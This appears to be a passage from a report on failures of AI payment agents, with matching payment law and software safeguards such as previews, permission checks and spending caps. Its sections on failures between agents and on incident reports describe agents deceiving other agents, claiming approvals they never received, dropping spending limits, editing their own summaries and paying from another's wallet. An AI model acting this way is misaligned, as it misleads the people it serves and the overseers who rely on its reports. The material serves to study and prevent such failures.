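### Wrong-wallet selection

Yin ranks choosing the wrong wallet as the second most common failure but gives no counts to support this.

The failure is easy to misread. Suppose a user has two wallets, one empty and one with 500 USDT, and asks an agent to send 200. The agent picks the empty wallet, and the tool returns an insufficient-funds error. The user knows there is enough money and may try again, or buy USDT they don't need.

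Yin's remedy is to record every balance under four headings, which are the wallet, the ledger, the address and the kind of token or account:

balance = s(wallet, ledger, address, protocol)

Yin keeps the first heading, even though no ordinary payment changes it, because a record without it can show only that 200 USDT is missing. With the heading, the software can show the user which wallet was empty and suggest the other one.

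The class covers only wallets that have no money. If the user's second wallet belongs to a business and holds 5,000 USDT, and the agent uses it to pay a private bill, the payment will go through. The amount and recipient are right, and the balance check passes. The user may discover the error months later, when an accountant asks about the payment. This silent error is worse than the one in the table, and none of the nine classes describes it.

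### Sorting by what happened to the money

Yin also offers a classification by effect. Let *τ* be the payment that the agent commits to and shows in a preview, and let *R* be the collection of payments that take place because of one request. The software has done its job if

*R* = ∅ or *R* = {*τ*}

In words, either nothing happened or the payment in the preview happened exactly once. *R* has to count repeats, or two identical purchases would look like one.

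A payment can therefore go wrong in three ways. It can go out without having appeared in a preview, which the "false" flag made possible. The right payment can go out twice, as the bitcoin purchase did. Or the software can alter the payment after the preview. For instance, if a wallet holds only $150, a tool might send $150 instead of the $200 the user approved.

An investigator can apply this scheme without knowing the cause of a failure, using only the preview and the ledger. The scheme sets aside class 5, because a service that finds no route moves no money. Yin calls that class the only exception, but the recorded case of class 7 looks similar, because the outdated conclusion only blocked payments.

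The scheme can also miss the effects of a longer plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to exchange dollars for ether and then move the ether to another ledger. The exchange succeeds, but the move fails. Every completed payment was previewed and happened only once, yet the user now holds ether where they never wanted to keep it. Yin acknowledges this gap and leaves it open.

Yin recorded the failures before writing the rules meant to prevent them. The rules fit the failures well, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because Yin had already seen every case.

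### Failures between agents

Yin's agents all work for one user. Different problems appear when agents represent different people, such as a buyer and a seller, and neither can see the other's files. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 recorded runs of such systems across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations. They describe 20 failure modes in four groups:

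| Group | Modes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent never contacts the one that holds a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Two agents file different records of the same agreement |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction and carries on |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent claims an approval that it never received |

Two of the modes directly affect spending rules. Scope distortion occurs when an agent passes on a task but drops, changes or broadens one of its limits. The café owner might tell a main agent never to pay more than $200 without asking. If that agent tells a purchasing agent only to "keep beans in stock", the second agent never receives the limit. Pinning the rule in the first agent's context would not help, because no compaction has occurred and the rule may still be there. The researchers suggest repairing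 either the model or the protocol that the agents use to communicate. The protocol could, for example, require a field for spending limits.

The other mode, temporal-validity failure, occurs when an agent acts outside the period when its permission is valid. An owner might approve an order only if the agent places it by Friday, but the agent places it the following Monday. An agent also fails this way if it acts before a new permission takes effect or after the owner has withdrawn an old one. The limit may be correct in every record, so the software has to compare dates to find the problem, not just compare the amount with the limit.

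In another kind of failure, a lineage discontinuity, nobody can trace an action back to the permission behind it. This makes all the other kinds harder to tell apart. If the café's records show a payment of $380 but not which instruction led to it, the owner can't tell whether an agent dropped the limit or relied on an approval that had expired.

One simulated case involved a disputed payment of $428. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent gave different tracking numbers to the agent of an escrow platform, a service that holds the money until the goods arrive. The seller's agent also claimed that the parcel's postcode matched the order, although the record it had filed showed a different one. The platform's agent noticed the conflict between the tracking numbers but accepted the claim about the postcode. It held the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

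Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this case as "detection without consequence", a verification failure. No payment took place, so a classification based on what happened to the money would not count it as a failure, although the buyer would. The case also has elements of both error and attack, because the seller's agent was deceptive and the platform's agent was only credulous. An investigator could reasonably give each agent its own label.

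Software did much of the sorting in this study, and people then checked the tags that mattered most. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some failures. They also make no claim about how often each mode occurs, so the number of modes in a group doesn't indicate its importance.

### Four cases under different schemes

OpenAI uses a much broader category, misalignment, for its public incident reports. Journalists differ on what the term means. ITPro uses it for actions by a model or agent that humans didn't intend, and Grigera Naón for behaviour that goes against instructions or safety rules. The table classifies four cases from earlier sections under both definitions and the two more detailed schemes.

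| Case | Yin's nine classes | Shekkizhar and colleagues' 20 modes | Unintended action by the model? | Against instructions or safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde sends its whole balance | None | None | Yes | Unclear |
| An agent buys bitcoin twice | Phantom failure | No re-check, if the payment tool counts as another agent | Yes | Yes |
| The text "false" skips a preview | Preview bypass | None | No | No |
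| Compaction removes a spending rule | None | Scope distortion is closest | Yes | Yes |

Lobstar Wilde's gift is the largest loss of the four, and neither detailed scheme covers it. Yin's paper lists a model's choice of the wrong payment as a possible fault, but deliberately leaves it out of the nine classes because software can't reliably decide what a person meant. A preview in the wallet would have shown 52.4 million tokens, and the wallet would have sent exactly that payment once. The scheme for agents that represent different people doesn't apply either, because there was only one agent.

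The gift was unintended, because it went against the agent's own plan, but it is hard to tell whether it also broke an instruction. The agent routinely gave tokens to strangers, and Pash's account includes no rule about the size of a gift.

The "false" flag fault fits only Yin's scheme. The model had asked for a preview, so there was no misbehaviour to record in a scheme based on how models behave. Jin and colleagues' survey of faults on GitHub had no category for type errors either. A company that tracked only its models' misbehaviour could leave this fault unfixed for years.

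The double purchase fits best, but the label "phantom failure" can mislead. It points to the payment tool, when the remaining problem was the agent's habit of retrying. "No re-check" describes that problem more closely, although Shekkizhar and colleagues define it for claims by another party's agent, and Yin's two programs both worked for the same user.

Scope distortion describes the result well in the case of the lost spending rule, since the instruction lost its limit. But the term is defined as a problem in handovers between agents, and in compaction an agent hands the work over to its own next step. A developer who took the label literally would look for the fault in the messages between agents, where it isn't.

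On the looser reading, three of the four cases count as misalignment, but those three each needed a different repair, so the category is little help in choosing one.

Incident records would be more useful if they kept these matters in separate fields. For Lobstar Wilde, the entry could read as follows:

- Kind: error
- Where it began: a session reset removed a balance from the context
- Effect: one payment, more than 800 times too large
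- Check that could have stopped it: subtracting the balance before the trade from the balance after it
- Permission: the agent was free to make gifts, with no known limit

Anyone could then count failures by cause, effect or missing check without reclassifying the case. If new evidence supported the decimal-point theory, only the second and fourth lines would need to change.

### What incident counts leave out

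The OECD's public database of AI incidents attributes the Lobstar Wilde transfer to a misread request rather than a lost balance. A researcher using it to count failures by cause would miss the most prominent memory failure and count one too many misunderstood requests. A total of financial losses would be equally unreliable, because the gift's paper value was several times what the recipient got for it.

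The case is at least on record, because the agent had an audience on X, the transfer was on a public ledger and the sum was large enough for the news. A firm whose agent pays a supplier twice gets no such publicity and has some reason to avoid it. Even people who want to share their failures may withhold details. Yin published totals but not individual transactions, because these would permanently link a real wallet's history to a named person. The paper also warns that it probably under-counts both phantom successes and indexer lag.

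The number of cases in a database depends on how many occur, how many of those somebody notices, and how many of those somebody reports:

recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share reported

This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose agents suffer 50 thefts and 200 payment errors in a year. Owners notice 80% of the thefts and report half of those, so 20 thefts enter the database. They notice only 25% of the errors, since many are small or look like normal payments, and report a tenth of those, so five errors enter the database. The database then contains four times as many thefts as errors, although errors were four times as common.

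OpenAI's reports have the same problem. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a process for disclosing cases, and released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose a case, according to ITPro, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

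Grigera Naón counted 19 incidents on the company's public list by mid-October. The company added the test-wallet case that month because somebody had gone back through old runs, but the model had used the wallet in June. The count therefore doesn't show that the company's models behaved worse in the autumn. A company that never audited its old runs would have a shorter list and might look safer.

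The reports on the list also cover very different numbers of instances. The September report on the model that edited its own summaries covers 27, while the test-wallet report covers one.

Scores for completed work can hide failures too. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated disputes, two agents filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the seller's agent had revealed confidential information, and it scored 4 out of 10 in a separate review of its messages. A count of finished tasks would include this case as a success, along with the case of the model that paid its fee from somebody else's wallet.

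## How payment law treats an agent's mistake

Suppose a customer gives an agent her debit card details and asks it to pay a $50 phone bill, but the agent pays $5,000. The law could treat this payment as unauthorised because she never agreed to $5,000, as erroneous because the amount is wrong, or as her own payment because she gave the agent her card details.

If she disputes the payment with her bank, American rules mostly support the third answer, while European rules are more open to argument. She has a better claim against the phone company, because she owed it only $50.

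### Unauthorised transfers in the United States

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. A consumer whose card is stolen and used loses at most $50 if she reports it missing within two business days of noticing.

The definition of an unauthorized transfer, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, covers transfers that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

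The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation E and publishes official comments on it. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave. The same seems to apply to a consumer whose agent pays a hundred times too much.

It probably doesn't help the customer that the comment refers to a person and software isn't one. If a company runs the agent, the company is the person that received her card details. If she runs the agent on her own computer, a court may see it as a tool and treat the transfer as hers. The payment also settled her $50 bill, so she got some benefit from it.

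She can still limit further losses by telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. If the agent then sends another $5,000, the second transfer is unauthorised.

Lawyers differ on how clear the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another firm, warns that banks may bear the risk of agents' mistakes. The CFPB's comments on unauthorised transfers and errors don't mention AI agents, so Goodwin's view depends on extending a rule about people to AI agents.

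### When a transfer counts as an error

Banks must also correct errors. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, lists seven kinds of error, including an "incorrect" transfer to or from the account. A $5,000 payment for a $50 bill is incorrect in the everyday sense, but the legal term may cover only transfers that differ from the instruction the bank received.

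The official comments suggest the narrower meaning but don't settle the question. When a consumer disputes a card purchase, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* requires the bank to verify the information behind the transfer, for example by requesting the sales receipt and comparing the amounts. Another comment, on direct deposits, describes a wrong amount as one that differs from the transmitted instructions. Neither comment requires the bank to find out what the customer meant.

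The result therefore depends on where the extra zeros came from.

| What happened | Likely treatment under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent ordered $50 and the bank sent $5,000 | Error, which the bank must correct |
| The agent agreed to $50 and the seller charged $5,000 | Probably an error, if the receipt shows $50 |
| The agent ordered $5,000 | Probably the customer's own payment, but unsettled |
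| The agent ordered $5,000 after the customer had told the bank to refuse its payments | Unauthorised |

A bank can ignore a report of an incorrect transfer if the report arrives more than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the transfer. Someone who lets an agent pay the bills unattended could easily miss that deadline.

A bank that supplies the agent may be in a weaker position. Under the CFPB's comments, consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers made by a bank's employee. A customer could argue that the same reasoning applies to the bank's software, even though software is not an employee.

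None of this protects a business account such as the café's. For wires and similar business transfers, American states use Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, whose rule on excessive amounts applies if the customer and the bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The customer doesn't have to pay the excess if the customer followed the procedure and the bank would have caught the mistake had it done the same.

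### Mistakes in contracts with software

The customer's dealings with the phone company come under different law. She never agreed to pay $5,000 for anything, so she can normally reclaim the extra $4,950 as money paid by mistake. Her position is weaker if the agent makes the mistake when placing an order. If she wants one $50 box of tea and the agent orders a hundred, the seller can argue that it has a contract for $5,000.

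The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law for electronic contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA allows programs, which it calls electronic agents, to form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms.

The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, its version of Section 10, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but only if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. The text from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes also requires her to notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

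If she had typed 100 instead of 1 into a shop's website, and the site had no confirmation page, this rule could release her from the order. But her agent typed the number, and the rule covers an error "made by the individual". She might argue that errors made by a program acting for her count as her own, just as its contracts do. The wording doesn't clearly support that, so she may lose a protection she would have had if she had placed the order herself.

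Under another part of section 10, the buyer can still escape an error if both sides had agreed to use a procedure that detects errors, only the seller failed to follow it, and the procedure would have caught the error. Otherwise, section 10 leaves the matter to the contract and the general law of mistake.

### European Union rules, current and coming

The European Union's current rules are in the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015. Suppose an agent pays €5,000 on a €50 bill. Under PSD2, the payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If it was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day.

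PSD2 doesn't mention AI agents. If an agent pays €5,000 instead of €50, the customer can argue that she consented only to €50. The bank can reply that she agreed to treat correct credentials as consent, and that the agent supplied them for the €5,000 payment. Even if the payment counts as unauthorised, the bank can refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent with her credentials, and it may argue that giving them to an agent was grossly negligent.

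A separate right covers payments that the seller initiates, such as direct debits. The payer has eight weeks to reclaim the money if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This would help if the phone company had collected €5,000 under an open-ended authorisation, but not if the agent had entered €5,000 itself.

A new regulation and directive, the PSR and PSD3, will replace PSD2, but they were not yet law in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). If the texts appear in the EU's official journal between mid-January and the end of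 March 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

The main changes do little to help this customer. Banks will check the recipient's name on more transfers, but the phone company is the right recipient. Banks will also refund customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank, but no fraudster is involved here.

A separate EU proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, does address AI agents. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, Article 26 of the 11 November proposal covers consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Chargeflow's summary mentions no right to a refund for an agent's mistake.

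In the United States, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have changed who bears the loss when fraud induces a transfer, but no fraud induced the transfer in this case. The amendment also proposed to treat goods as an error if the consumer "or the designee of the consumer" didn't accept them. If that wording became law, it might help in the case of the 99 unwanted boxes of tea.

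### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on mistakes in contracts made through programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and offers on the exchange became scarce.

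Two traders had borrowed ether from the exchange Quoine. Its software wrongly flagged them as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, a trading company whose software offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, against a market price of about 0.04 bitcoin, whenever it had too few other prices to use.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades. The ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

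Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the traders had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one side can undo a contract by either of two routes:

- Under common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, and the other side must actually have known about it.
- In equity, a more flexible body of law, it is enough that the other side ought to have known, but that side must also have acted unconscionably.

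No person on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the court asked what Maxime Boonen, the director who programmed B2C2's software, knew between writing it and each trade. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to profit from that.

The majority said no. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely but hadn't ruled out a genuine one. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the court held that what he realised after the trades was irrelevant.

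The majority also found no mistake about a contract term, because both programs had traded at the prices their rules produced. The traders were wrong only in assuming that the exchange would work properly. Quoine lost on breach of contract, but the court overturned a finding that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a trader in Boonen's position would have thought on learning the facts. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance would therefore have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody else had yet acquired rights in the bitcoin.

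### From trading software to language models

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Much of a payment agent is deterministic. Yin's wallet service, for example, always read "false" as true because of a fault in code that a person wrote.

The court looked to the programmer because the programmer had decided what the software would do. A language model that adds two zeros to a phone bill isn't following a rule that anyone wrote. Models often vary their answers to the same question, but removing that variation would not solve the legal problem. Even if a model always paid $5,000 for this bill, its developers wouldn't have chosen that result and couldn't have found it beforehand by inspecting the model.

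A court could look instead to the company that trained the model, the developer of the harness, or the owner who gave the instructions. Part of the Singapore test may still apply, because it also covers anyone running the software who learns of a mistake before the contract is made and lets the software continue. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that might have "a mind of its own".

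In the tea example, the outcome depends on what the seller knew. The buyer might win even under the majority's test if the seller's developer had built the software to exploit agents' ordering mistakes, but she would probably lose if the software accepts every order. Mance's approach would help her only if a seller looking at the order would recognise it as a mistake, and a seller that also supplies cafés might not find a hundred boxes unusual.

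### What the platforms' terms say

A customer who can't recover her money from her bank may seek it from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin sees the greater legal risk in these disputes, where the contract between the customer and the company matters a great deal.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the published terms of companies that offer AI trading agents. These agents buy investments rather than pay bills, but they raise the same question of who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. At Robinhood, the customer assumes all risk for an agent's trades. Robinhood provides a separately funded account, which limits the loss, and sends a notification for each trade. It can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could reveal a mistake but doesn't oblige Robinhood to pay for it.

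Coinbase likewise makes customers responsible for their trading and warns that its agent product's output may be inaccurate. Such terms don't decide every claim. In Minnesota, for instance, a contract can't take away a person's section 10 right to avoid the effect of their own typing error.

Card networks have their own procedures for disputed charges. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for purchases by agents. A customer whose agent overpaid would have to dispute the charge under an existing category.

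### A right to the money and a way to get it back

Quoine controlled the exchange's accounts, so it was technically able to reverse the trades, and it changed the balances back within a day. But its terms described a completed order as irreversible, and the court found that it had no right to cancel them.

If the agent sends the $5,000 in USDC to a stranger's address by mistake and the network finalises the payment, the customer may well have a legal claim, since the stranger has given nothing for the money. A court can order the stranger to repay her, but it can't change the public ledger. If she holds the wallet's key herself, there is also no bank to investigate the error.

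She first has to find out who controls the address and which country's courts can hear the case. By then the stranger may have spent the money or sold the tokens, as the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's transfer did within about fifteen minutes. Mance pointed out that a court might refuse to undo a trade once an innocent buyer had paid for the coins. The customer could still sue the stranger for the coins' value, but if she lost only a few thousand dollars, the legal fees might exceed what she recovered.

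## Checks and limits before money moves

Suppose an owner asks an agent to send $50, and the agent prepares a payment of $500. Software can require a preview, confirm that the wallet can cover the payment, and prevent it from being sent twice, but none of these steps checks that $500 is the amount the owner requested. If the wallet holds enough, the $500 will go out unless a person notices the extra zero or a limit blocks the payment.

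### Execution fidelity

Execution fidelity is a standard for payment software under which either nothing happens or the previewed payment happens exactly once. Yin also uses this standard as the test for sorting failures by their effect, and proves that the seven checks in the wallet service meet it under certain assumptions.

The software can compare a preview with a payment only if both are in the same form. Yin describes each by an amount and four coordinates, the same four the service uses to record balances. In one example, a user asks an agent to deposit all their USDC at Hyperliquid, an exchange with its own ledger.

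| | Wallet | Ledger | Address | Protocol | Amount in smallest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The user's | Arbitrum | The user's on Arbitrum | USDC | 54,331,159 |
| After | The user's | Hyperliquid | The user's on Hyperliquid | USDC in a trading account | 54,331,159 |

The wallet stays the same because one master secret controls both addresses. Before signing, the software can compare the payment with the preview column by column and catch any difference without interpreting the user's words.

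The proof allows for six kinds of fault:

| What may go wrong | What the service does |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wrong payment | Shows a preview, but can't tell that the payment is wrong |
| The balance changes after the agent plans the payment | Reads the balance again and refuses if there isn't enough |
| The outcome is unclear | Reports "uncertain", and reports success only after finding the payment |
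| The agent calls the tool again | Requires a look at the ledger before any retry |
| The same request arrives twice | Returns the stored response |
| A program makes the request while the user is away | Checks what that program may do |

The service also keeps the signing key locked until someone confirms a preview, or until a program acting for the user passes a permission check.

The proof rules out the three possible violations in turn:

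- No payment can leave the wallet without a signature. The software releases the key only for a previewed payment, and each request has one preview, so an unpreviewed payment can't go out.
- The checks on uncertain outcomes, retries and repeated messages prevent a second copy of the payment.
- The software never alters a payment to fit a lower balance, because the balance check refuses it instead.

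The proof is short because it assumes that the checks work and that nothing can bypass them. It also assumes that the keys are safe, the ledger doesn't reverse payments, and the network's computers report honestly. The "false" flag broke the first assumption, since the rule was sound but the code didn't follow it. Yin therefore recommends using the theorem to find faults, because if an unpreviewed payment goes out, one of the checks or assumptions must have failed.

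### The preview and the balance check

A preview in Yin's service shows the source, destination, fees and expected result, with the amount in both ordinary and smallest units. The tool checks the balance first, so the user doesn't get a request to approve a payment the wallet can't cover. It checks the balance again when the confirmation arrives.

The confirmation must refer to the same payment as the preview. Yin states this rule, but the paper's short example program doesn't enforce it. The program takes a request and a confirmation flag and signs if the flag is true, so an agent that previewed $50 and then confirmed $500 would get a signature for $500.

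A safer tool would store each preview under a number. After previewing a $50 payment as number 7, the agent would send only "confirm 7", so the amount couldn't change between preview and confirmation. The preview should expire after a few minutes, since fees and exchange rates change.

### Scoped permission

An agent that runs while its owner is away has no one to confirm its previews. Yin's service checks its permissions instead. Each agent has a credential that names the user, the agent and a set of permitted actions. If *P* is that set and *N* is the set of permissions a payment needs, the service accepts the request only when

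*N* ⊆ *P*

which means that every permission the payment needs is on the agent's list. An agent that may only transfer tokens can't exchange them, even if a message on a web page tells it to.

The service makes this check in one place, before a request reaches any tool, so that a developer who adds a tool can't forget it. The service also records who made each request and which permissions it needed.

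A permission check confirms that the agent may make transfers but doesn't verify the amount, so it can't replace a careful review of the transfer. In Yin's example, an agent sends ten units instead of one, and the transfer passes because both amounts require the same permission.

### The test on 60 requests

Yin tested the whole service on the 60 difficult requests mentioned earlier. For comparison, the same models received the same requests and tools without the instructions to preview, check and verify payments. The table shows how often the response was acceptable.

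| Model | With the checks | Without them | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 |

Gemini was cautious even without the checks, declining to use a payment tool for 46 of the 60 requests. Its 3.3-point gain with the checks amounts to two requests and could easily be chance. Yin concludes that testing only one model can make the same checks look essential or almost useless.

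The gains for Claude and MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is biased towards the checks. In the version without them, Yin gave the model one turn and recorded whether it tried to use a payment tool. The tool never ran, so the model could not see a result and reconsider. With the checks, a preview counted as acceptable whenever the request should not have gone through. The same tool call could therefore fail without the checks and pass with them.

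The test counted cautious refusals as acceptable, so an agent that refused everything would score well. Yin didn't measure how often the service blocked ordinary requests, so the test can't show how much the extra safety interferes with normal use.

A fourth model, GPT-5-nano, often ran out of time. Yin obtained results for only 19 to 22 requests in each condition with the checks. The model scored 36.8% with the checks, close to its 31.7% without them.

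Yin also tested five of the checks separately with small programs. Turning off a check reduced correctly handled cases from 20 out of 20 to between 5 and 8 for three of the checks, and to none for the other two. This confirms that the code does what Yin intended. But Yin wrote the checks, the programs and the test cases, and hasn't released the data, so nobody else can yet repeat the work.

### Lobstar Wilde under these checks

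Lobstar Wilde didn't use Yin's service. Suppose it had, with permission to transfer tokens while Pash was away.

The preview shows a transfer of all 52.4 million tokens. The wallet has enough tokens and the agent is allowed to make transfers, so the balance and permission checks pass and the service signs the payment.

The result is exactly the previewed payment, once. It satisfies the theorem, and the tokens are gone.

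Yin acknowledges this weakness in unattended operation and suggests adding rules on the content of a payment, such as spending caps, approved destinations and limits on how often an agent may pay. Yin considers these rules the most valuable extension of the service but hasn't built them.

### A set of limits with numbers

Suppose the café owner has $3,000 in the agent's account and asks a developer to enforce these limits in software:

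- At most $500 per payment
- At most $1,000 in any seven days
- At most 25% of the current balance per payment
- Payments only to approved recipients
- A 24-hour delay for payments above $300, during which the owner can cancel

The next table shows what happens to several payments. Unless noted otherwise, the account holds $3,000, the recipient is on the list, and the agent has spent nothing that week.

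| Attempted payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $240 for a machine part | Paid at once |
| $380 for coffee beans | Paid after 24 hours |
| $2,400 for the part, because of an extra zero | Refused, over $500 |
| $2,400 in eight payments of $300 | Three paid, five refused |
| $400 when the account holds $1,200 | Refused, over 25% of the balance |
| $150 to a new supplier | Refused, recipient not on the list |
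| $650 for an urgent repair | Refused, over $500 |

Splitting the $2,400 payment avoids both the per-payment cap and the delay, because no payment is above $300. The weekly cap stops the payments at $900, since a fourth would bring the total to $1,200. The delay would work better if the software added up recent payments to the same recipient before deciding whether to wait.

The weekly cap also has to apply to any seven-day period, as it does here, rather than to each calendar week. If the total reset every Monday, the agent could spend $1,000 on Sunday and another $1,000 a few hours later.

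A cap on the share of the balance that each payment can use can't replace a weekly cap. An agent that spends 25% of the remaining balance each time leaves 0.75 to the power *n* of the original balance after *n* payments. After ten payments, 5.6% is left, or about $169 of the original $3,000.

Limits for each recipient can fail in a similar way. An agent that may pay each of five suppliers $200 a week can spend $1,000 a week, and adding five more suppliers doubles this total without changing any amount the owner approved. Dakota, a payment provider, therefore requires a total limit before anyone can add a recipient to a rule with limits for each recipient. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period when they are due. Otherwise, an agent could schedule five payments of $300 while its recorded spending was still zero.

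The limits can also block legitimate payments, such as the $650 repair, because the software can't distinguish an urgent repair from a mistake. The café loses only a few minutes if the owner can approve this one payment from a phone, but it may lose a day's coffee sales if the owner is on a plane. A higher limit for the repair company could prevent the delay, but it could also let through a larger error in the company's bill.

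### The same limits for a wallet full of tokens

A $500 cap per payment would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, which ForkLog valued at $250,000. The software would need a price to convert the tokens into dollars, but a rough one would be enough, because the transfer would have passed only if the price were about 500 times too low.

A cap on the share of its balance that an agent can send in one transfer wouldn't require a token price. The intended gift of about 63,000 tokens was 0.12% of the agent's holding, and the actual gift was 100%, so even a 10% cap would have allowed the first and blocked the second. But the same cap would block legitimate gifts from an almost empty wallet, where an agent that buys $300 worth of tokens for a gift has to send its whole balance.

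A list of approved recipients wouldn't suit this agent, because it gave its tokens to strangers. A delay would have helped only if Pash had received a notice and looked at it in time.

### Where to enforce a limit

An owner can put a limit in the prompt, the harness, the payment provider's settings or the wallet itself.

| Place | Does it survive a lost context? | How a wrong payment can still get out |
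|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only if the harness restores it | The model overlooks or misreads the rule |
| Harness | Yes | Another program uses the same key, or the agent runs a command that avoids the harness |
| Payment provider | Yes | The agent pays from another account |
| Smart-contract wallet | Yes | The agent pays from another wallet, or the contract has a bug |

Pinning makes a rule in the prompt more reliable, but the model still has to follow it. The harness can refuse a payment regardless of what the model writes. It has to save its running total of spending to disk, or a crash will reset the agent's budget.

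Jin and colleagues recommend that the harness authenticate each request, check that the tool is allowed, and validate the ledger, address and amount before a separate service signs anything. If any check fails or times out, the software should stop. Each step should record the same request number so that an investigator can trace a payment back to the permission that allowed it.

A payment provider can apply a limit to every payment from an account, including payments made by programs outside the harness. A single-use card with a $400 limit protects the owner even if the harness has a bug.

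A wallet on a public ledger has no provider, but it can be a smart contract, a program on the ledger that decides which payments to allow. Algithami describes ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard that separates ownership of a key from the authority to approve a payment, so a wallet can have its own rules. The owner can give the agent a restricted key and later revoke it on the ledger. The agent's key must not allow changes to the rules, or the agent could raise its own payment limit.

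Yin thinks such wallets would be a cleaner way to restrict agents on Ethereum and compatible ledgers. The service doesn't use them because it also controls accounts on other systems, where they wouldn't work.

### How projects responded to reported problems

Developers often add checks like these only after somebody reports that they are missing. Jin and colleagues classified 377 issues and looked at how projects had responded to all but one, which was no longer available.

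| Response | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive, such as a fix, a test or useful guidance | 205 | 54.5% |
| Administrative only, such as a label or closing the issue | 82 | 21.8% |
| None visible | 78 | 20.7% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2.9% |

Of the 117 issues about missing security controls, the largest category, 55 (47%) received a substantive response. Another 36 received only administrative attention, so a closed issue doesn't mean that the project has added the missing control.

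Some of the fixes closely resemble the checks in Yin's service. Teleton Agent had a mode in which the agent could run any command on the computer, and its developers added access controls for individual tools. SeekerClaw accepted some invalid Solana addresses until its developers made validation stricter. They also made the agent ask before using the camera or location. The starknet-agentic project moved signing into a separate service with its own rules, so that a fault in the main application wouldn't expose the power to sign.

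These figures are approximate. Language models classified the responses; the two main models agreed on 76.1% of the issues, and a third settled the rest. The researchers collected the responses on 7 August 2026, so projects had less time to deal with recent reports than with older ones. The study doesn't measure whether the fixes prevented any wrong payments.

### Signed mandates

The seller and the card company cannot see a limit set in one owner's harness. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts limits in signed records called mandates, which both companies can check. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

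AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, with approval for one exact order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase by an agent whose owner is away:

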